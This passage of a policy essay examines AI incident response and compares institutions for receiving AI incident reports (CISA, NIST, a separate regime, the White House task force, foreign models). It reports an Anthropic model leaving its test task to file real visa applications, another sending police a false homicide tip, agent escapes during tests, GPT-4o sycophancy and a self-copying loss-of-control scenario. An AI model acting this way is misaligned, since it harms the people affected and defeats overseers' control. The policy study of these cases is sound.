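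Definitions of a cybersecurity incident mostly exclude harm that involves no attacker, so they set no threshold for it, and the AI safety field has not supplied one. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way to sort AI incidents by urgency and no widely adopted system for recording near-misses, which older high-risk industries collect routinely. A duty officer who receives three strange complaints therefore has no rule for judging whether three is a lot. If she wanted to warn CISA, she would have to leave much of its form blank.

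The repair is also partly a matter of opinion. After an intrusion, responders can check whether the intruder's software is gone, but OpenAI had to decide how agreeable a chatbot should be. The version it restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In Arkansas, less of the repair was a matter of opinion. A programmer could correct the mistakes with diabetes and cerebral palsy, but a government has to decide how many hours of help a person deserves, and no test can show that its answer is right.

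### Outages, misconfigurations and human error

A good reply is that technical responders have always dealt with events that had no attacker. They restore services after power cuts, undo bad settings and recover files that colleagues delete by mistake. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

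Microsoft's records strongly support this reply. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and studied the most severe ones in detail. Of these, 27.2 percent were caused by infrastructure, 24.5 percent by configuration problems, 21.5 percent by code bugs, 14.1 percent by incorrect use by customers and 12.7 percent by operators' errors. None of the five categories requires an attacker. Engineers handled 15.2 percent by returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and another 19.7 percent cleared up on their own.

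Some privacy failures also belong with the security team. The AI Incident Database's review of August to October 2025 lists a report that Microsoft's Copilot was showing content from code repositories whose owners had since made them private. Such exposure is a loss of confidentiality even without a break-in, and a competent security team would know how to respond to it.

Most of Microsoft's severe generative AI incidents involved slow services (49.8 percent) or failed deployments (35.7 percent), which a machine can detect. In the other 14.5 percent, the service gave a bad answer without reporting an error, or a content filter worked incorrectly. Users often had to point these out. People rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents also took about 70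 percent longer on average to bring under control.

Part of that difference probably reflects new products, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data are also almost three years old, and monitoring has surely improved since then. Still, even Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, who argues that AI incidents need no new discipline, concedes in his abstract for NIST's workshop that "silent drift in model behavior" may not set off conventional alerts.

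Microsoft's severity levels also pose a problem for handling harm spread thinly across many people. A severe incident at Microsoft typically disrupts service for many customers. Low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers leave them open when the impact seems small. If 5,000 people each received one dangerous answer, such a system could easily log their complaints as 5,000 minor tickets.

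The reply therefore works well only after someone decides that there is an incident. OpenAI's engineers needed no new methods to change a prompt and restore an older model over a few days. But the delay before that decision can be far longer than the response. In Arkansas the ordinary procedure never started, because a wrong number of care hours caused neither an outage nor an alert.

### Practices that fill the gap

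Complaint intake is the most obvious remedy, because in both cases the people affected were among the first to notice. BNH.AI's *AI IR Checklist Identification* lists the lack of any way for consumers to appeal as itself an AI failure. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI for decisions offer a complaint procedure with human review, so that people don't have to go to court.

An appeal procedure can miss a fault that affects several people if staff treat each appeal as a separate dispute. An official might restore one person's care hours and never learn that a colleague had done the same for six others. Someone has to compare the complaints, ideally each week, to see how many concern the same decision or the same model version and whether the number is rising. They need a record of what each person asked, what the system answered and what happened next. Sidhu and colleagues note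 that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report, so the form should not ask them to explain the fault.

Complaints also need to reach people who can act on them. In Microsoft's data, about 14 percent of the AI incidents that people reported had to move between teams, compared with about 9 percent of those that came from monitors. A monitor's ticket identifies the service that failed, whereas a customer only knows that the answer was wrong. OpenAI's leaders received the March 2025 emails directly, which should have been the best possible channel, but the emails made little difference to the April release.

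Monitoring the model's behaviour as well as the machines can find problems that nobody complains about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers do this in layers. Quick filters check each request and answer, slower and more careful classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and other systems periodically search the stored logs for patterns. Users lose some privacy, because this involves keeping and reading conversations that may be very personal.

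Some evidence suggests that behavioural monitoring helps. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the withdrawal. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's later claim that it reduced answers falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. This is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI set the standard and measured its own performance against it. In the earlier illustration, a reduction of that size would still leave between 1,000 and 1,750 people seriously harmed. Human reviewers can't make up the difference either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with millions of messages.

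Simpler systems need much simpler monitoring. Hoffmann describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. ETS required two staff members to agree before it invalidated a result, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Reviewers who listened to one recording at a time tended to trust the software. Anyone who had looked at the overall rate would have known that cheating could not be that common. An alert for any flag rate above about 20 percent would therefore have helped more than the second reviewer did.

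A severity scale based on harm would provide the missing threshold. The MIT AI Risk Repository rates every incident in the AI Incident Database on a scale that covers ten categories of harm, and visitors can filter the results by severity. This is evidence that such a scale works for sorting press reports after the fact, but much weaker evidence that a tired duty officer could use one during an incident with incomplete information.

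A company's severity scale should probably measure how badly the worst-affected person has been hurt separately from how many people have used the faulty system. A high score on either should be enough to declare an incident. In Arkansas, one confirmed case of a disabled person losing necessary care would have qualified, without proof of a pattern. With GPT-4o, the harm to any one user was uncertain that weekend, but the number of people exposed was enormous, and this alone justified waking someone up. Georgetown researchers whose proposals Sidhu and colleagues review would also record whether the harm can be undone and whether the person had a choice about using the system. Both are good reasons to rate a benefits algorithm higher than an optional chatbot feature.

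None of this helps if the people who spot the problem have no power to act. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good. Under that rule, the team that thought the April version felt off would have had a much stronger case for blocking it. The rule is hard to keep because flattery is popular. According to The Decoder, OpenAI brought a warmer tone back to ChatGPT that October, after adding stricter safeguards. The commercial pressure to make the same mistake remains, though the change doesn't mean OpenAI broke its rule.

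Companies also have a legal reason to keep poor records of accidents. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told NIST's workshop in May 2026 that companies need to catalogue failures to improve their products, but that the same catalogue is evidence in a product liability case. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), he calls accident data "politically challenging" for this reason, and security data commercially simpler. He adds that governments also have an interest in collecting accident data because they use a lot of AI. An agency like the one in Arkansas could start with its own systems, without waiting for any company to volunteer.

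The least developed practice is telling the people affected. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 48 of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer. Some companies will have responded without the database recording it, but 5 percent is very low. Security teams have long written to customers after data breaches, and they could use the same mailing lists and templates here. For a benefits algorithm, the letter should give the old decision, the corrected one and the date from which any missing payments or care will be made good. A chatbot company could show a notice in the product to everyone who used the faulty version, warning them plainly not to rely on advice it gave between two dates.

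## Choosing which institution should receive AI incidents

A company that has found an AI failure and warned the people affected may also have to tell the government, but it often isn't clear which agency to tell. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2026. During a test, it had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In another case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

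Neither model seems to have broken into anything, so Anthropic would have had to leave much of CISA's form for AI security incidents blank. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company contacted the State Department and a new White House task force. For the longer term, legislators and researchers have proposed expanding the role of existing cybersecurity bodies, building a separate regime for AI, or sending attacks and malfunctions to different institutions.

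### Extending the cybersecurity bodies

The smallest extension would be to use a team that already exists, the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon's CERT. CERT's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, is a federally funded research center operating under an Air Force contract, according to the notice on Turri's slides. The team can coordinate vendors' work on a reported flaw, but it can't force a vendor to answer or fine one that doesn't. This lack of power is partly an advantage, since a company that tells CERT about a flaw isn't reporting itself to a regulator. But CERT's method depends on a flaw that vendors can fix, and a false homicide tip would be hard to write up as one.

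In 2024, members of Congress proposed a larger role for the cyber agencies. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have had NIST and CISA add AI to the national catalogues of software vulnerabilities and set up a public database of voluntary reports on both security and safety incidents. The bill's sponsors evidently thought a cyber agency could collect both, although CISA excluded safety from its own playbook the following January. A more modest House bill from Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer would have directed NIST to add AI to its vulnerability database and consider a process for voluntary incident reports. Neither bill became law.

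The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies on response teams rather than databases. Its reason for adding AI to existing response plans is to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon). Systems can fail without an attacker, so this covers more than the usual work of the teams the administration wants to equip. It still wouldn't cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time, because no critical service stops.

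In August 2026, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include data centers, AI chips, model weights and the systems that developers use to evaluate and align their models. Companies in the 16 existing sectors can get incident response services, security software and threat intelligence, often for free.

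Kelly and Maksimov mainly argue that many services depend on a handful of foundation models, so a single attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov adds that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross between them. Designating AI as its own critical infrastructure sector might also settle whether CIRCIA covers AI developers. The law will apply to companies in critical infrastructure sectors, so a developer in a designated AI sector would find it hard to argue that it isn't covered.

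The argument about shared models applies equally when there is no attacker. Suppose an update makes a widely used model confuse milligrams with micrograms. Hospitals, pharmacies and insurers would all have the same problem on the same day, and none of them would find an intruder. CISA would be a good agency to work out who uses the model and warn them. But Kelly and Maksimov want CISA to manage cyberthreats, so their proposal would leave this fault without a lead agency.

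Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, thinks the government will eventually cover at least the frontier models, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. He also predicted that departments would fight over which of them leads on AI security, and less than two months later the White House in effect started such a fight.

### A separate regime for AI

The most detailed proposal for a separate regime is *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, a company that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The developer would divide each broad claim into narrower ones and support those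 with evidence. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

One of Ortega's examples is a claim that the model can't help a technical user who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Suppose a web designer with no security training uses the model after its release to break into a practice server that she owns. She has harmed nobody and broken no law, but the claim is now weaker. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of finding out. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause. It could then require every relevant developer, including competitors that had no incident, to improve its procedures.

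This definition avoids most of the arguments that make other definitions slow to apply, because nobody has to decide whether an agent had lawful authority, whether its action was uninstructed or whether an attacker was involved. The developer has already decided what it is relying on and only has to notice when something undermines that. Near-misses count automatically. The agency's powers are also less novel than they may sound, since Ortega models them on American regimes for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

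One objection is that the developer writes the claims and can make them vague. "The model does not materially increase cyber risk" is much harder to weaken with evidence from an incident than a claim about a particular kind of user. The agency could list claims that every safety case must contain, but it would then need experts in model behaviour before the first incident as well as after it.

The proposal is also narrow. Ortega chose it for the most extreme threats, which he compares to accidents that could kill thousands of people, and applies it only to systems already available to the public. But the escapes of summer 2026 happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the cases earlier, for models that only their own staff use. After those escapes, earlier cases look like a necessary part of the regime. Even then, Anthropic's visa applications would have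 counted only if the case included a claim that the model stays within its assigned task.

Somani and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institute, studied how to prepare for loss of control, which they define as a situation where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. An official who learned that a model was copying itself onto outside computers would therefore have to decide, without an agreed standard, whether to start an emergency response.

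They recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track large computing resources, and consider making reporting compulsory. Developers would write escalation protocols and rehearse them. Employees would get channels for disclosing problems and protection when they use them, which could help if a company's managers preferred to wait.

RAND's argument for separate planning is that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, because containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. This is a good reason to prepare stronger measures in advance, such as arrangements with cloud companies to shut off computing power, but a weaker reason to create a new agency. Somani and his co-authors also want better cybersecurity, and CISA or a new body could run such a plan equally well.

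Other proposals for AI reporting cover more everyday harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) addresses harm to safety and rights, but not attacks in which outsiders compromise a system. It would let users and victims report, as well as companies. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly propose combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The applicant whom a biased model refused a benefit could report it under either of these proposals but not under Ortega's, although he accepts that consumers may also need a way to report.

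The new institution could even be private. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pay for shared safety research. The members would have money at stake in each other's accidents, which would give them a strong reason to find out what went wrong, and they already employ most of the people who could do so. However, they would also all want to keep the results to themselves, and an insurer can't order an emergency shutdown of a company that isn't a member.

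### Dividing attacks from malfunctions

Under NIST's plan of May 2026, the agency's information technology laboratory and its AI center would run two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI. The other would write recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety".

Raunak and Cihon based the plan on two questions: whether existing guidance is sufficient, and whether the resulting incidents are different. If someone steals a model's weights, responders can use most of SP 800-61 as it stands, and a revision can fill the gaps. Much less of the guide applies to a model that encourages delusions. Separating the two kinds of incident lets NIST quickly improve its guidance on the familiar kind without waiting for agreement on the other, and it needs no new law.

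NIST had already divided its May workshop the same way, with one session and set of discussion groups for attacks and another for misuse and malfunction. The participants' discussions are therefore weak evidence that the work should be divided this way.

NIST published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. Besides the revision of SP 800-61, NIST plans work on monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities. None of this settles who should receive a report. The wording on malfunctions also seems weaker than in May, when NIST planned recommendations for responding to them. It is now "exploring new resources" for developers. Such resources would help a laboratory whose agent escapes, but would be less useful to a state agency that bought a faulty benefits algorithm, because the agency doesn't develop models.

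The division also has a practical weakness. Hacking by a paying customer would fall under misuse and malfunction, but the people who can trace it work on attacks. A break-in by an escaped agent needs both the people who work on attacks and those who work on misuse and malfunction. NIST can handle this overlap in written guidance with cross-references between documents, but an institution that receives reports needs a rule for which group handles each one, and NIST hasn't proposed one.

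### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, before any of these plans had created an institution to receive AI incidents in general. Its purpose, quoted by Geller, is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office.

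On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, these four declared that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't make clear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system for the developers. This system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. It also started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027.

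The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which includes channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. Hoefer argues that the two efforts have different scopes, because the task force is looking at many kinds of incidents and the guidance concerns only agents that cross their operators' limits. That is true of a jailbreak, which the guidance doesn't cover. But if an agent escaped from a test and hacked a hospital, the developer could reasonably report it to either Michael or the three agencies, and would probably have to guess which of them expected the report.

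CISA has no visible part in the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warn that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The criticism is fair for attacks, because CISA knows the utilities and hospitals that would need a warning, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies mostly don't. The task force does have some cyber expertise, since Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, leads one of its working groups with Clayton.

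Adding CISA now would help less than it would have two years ago. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead it. In late November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described turnover across the administration's top cybersecurity posts. A reporting system depends on people who stay long enough for companies to get to know them, and the government currently can't guarantee that in its cybersecurity posts.

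The task force's membership creates a different problem for developers. It includes Ferguson, whose agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. If either company sends the task force a frank account of what went wrong, that account will reach someone who is already investigating the company.

The task force may have recognised this, since its November meeting also covered the legal risks of reporting attacks, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news blog of the software company Emergent, reports that officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. If that account is right, the administration moved from threats to incentives in about five weeks. Such advice wouldn't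 bind state regulators or stop an injured person from suing.

### What other governments chose

The European Union has separate institutions for receiving reports of AI incidents and cybersecurity incidents. The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of this arrangement. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, but officials in California said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

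The difference probably comes from the definitions, because California's mostly require an injury, while the EU code counts serious cybersecurity breaches. It can't come from having a separate AI regime, since California also has a dedicated AI law. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent external investigation. European officials therefore heard about the incident, but nobody outside OpenAI had to check the company's explanation.

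The UK had no central body to receive AI incident reports when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the question in 2024. Some regulators collected reports of certain incidents, but the think tank judged that these were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from frontier AI, such as abuse or dangerous advice from AI companions. It wanted the technology department to stop learning about such harms from the news. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias, so people harmed by a biased model would have little reason to contact the institute. It still studies loss of control, and its staff dealt with the escapes in their own July test.

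The criteria that Japan's AI Safety Institute added to the American response cycle could improve how a company handles a malfunction, but they don't give the company a new place to report one.

China's cyberspace regulator has considered a draft measure under which companies would report harms from frontier models in the same way as cybersecurity incidents, according to *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of national rules. Companies would no longer have to decide which kind of incident they had before reporting it. However, China's existing AI reporting rules mostly concern unlawful information, and a regulator with that priority may focus more on forbidden content than on dangerous medical advice.

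### How the designs compare

The table applies the same tests to each arrangement. The second column describes the American cyber bodies as they are now, and the third mainly describes Ortega's proposal.

| Test | Cybersecurity bodies | Separate regime | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Little, until CIRCIA takes effect | Strong, but only with a new law | Each body keeps the powers it has |
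| Expertise in model behaviour | Limited | The agency would have to hire it | Some already, at NIST's AI center |
| Trust of those who report | Built over decades, damaged by staff cuts | Untested; the power to impose changes may discourage candour | Depends on who receives malfunctions |
| Harm without an attacker | Mostly excluded | Included if it threatens national security | Included, perhaps only for serious harms |
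| Speed | Hours, for attacks | Within 24 hours of discovery | Fast unless the cause is unclear |
| Risk of hidden harm | High, because secrecy is routine | High, because of the focus on national security | Lower, if the rules differ for malfunctions |

Companies have reported incidents without being required to, which supporters of voluntary reporting can cite in reply to the weakness in the first row. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications without a legal order, and CERT has operated on a voluntary basis since 1988. But a vendor usually wants CERT's help with a flaw it has to fix anyway, while a developer gains much less from admitting that its model fooled the police. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, hacked firms and government evaluators. Nobody can count the incidents that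 these sources missed or didn't disclose, so the record of voluntary reporting may look better than it is.

Any arrangement would have trouble hiring experts, because AI companies pay far more than the government does. One objection to separate bodies is that they would scatter the few available specialists. The government could avoid this by keeping them in one place and lending them out. NIST's AI center is the obvious choice in the United States, since it already tests models and helped write the October guidance. It is easier to talk to because it isn't a regulator, but it would need a law to let it demand records.

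In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that passed before Anthropic detected the tip. A 24-hour rule that starts at discovery would have saved a week or two at most, and the choice of institution has little effect on the time before detection. A receiving body could still shorten that time a little by giving outsiders an easy way to ask whether a strange message came from a model. A detective with a suspicious tip could then prompt the developer to search its logs.

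Trust and openness are harder to reconcile. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Security agencies would naturally keep the report secret, which is right for an unfixed software flaw because publishing it would help attackers. But secrecy about a malfunction mostly protects the developer. Users who haven't heard about a dangerous answer can't avoid it, and parents can't judge a chatbot if only intelligence agencies know about its failures.

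To its credit, the task force demanded that Anthropic show "immediate and full transparency" with the public and the affected organisations. Anthropic published a report that evening, but Curi and colleagues found that it gave no details about the other government agencies involved. The task force could have published those details itself.

Aviation offers a better compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so injured passengers can still sue but must rely on other evidence. Ortega models his regime on both agencies but lets a single agency investigate incidents and impose changes. Separating these roles would probably lead to franker reports. It would also address GovAI's complaint about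 the EU, because an independent investigator would check the developer's account.

The case for leaving attacks with the cybersecurity bodies is strong, because they know whom to warn and their usual secrecy suits information about attacks. The United States would do better to repair CISA than to replace it. Malfunctions and control incidents should go to an investigator with access to models, a duty to publish and no power to punish. Expanding NIST's AI center into this role would be quicker than starting a new agency. NIST's remit would have to extend beyond national security and public safety, at least for faults that affect many people. Otherwise, no institution would be responsible for cases like the benefits algorithm.

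A company shouldn't have to choose which institution to report to on the first day. Michael's system could take every report, send it to both CISA and NIST when the cause is unknown, and tell the company within hours who is handling it. Both agencies would have to agree to respond to these reports, and the Federal Trade Commission would have to get its evidence some other way. Congress would have to require by law that the reports be published, because the Pentagon would otherwise tend to withhold reports sent to an intake system it owns.
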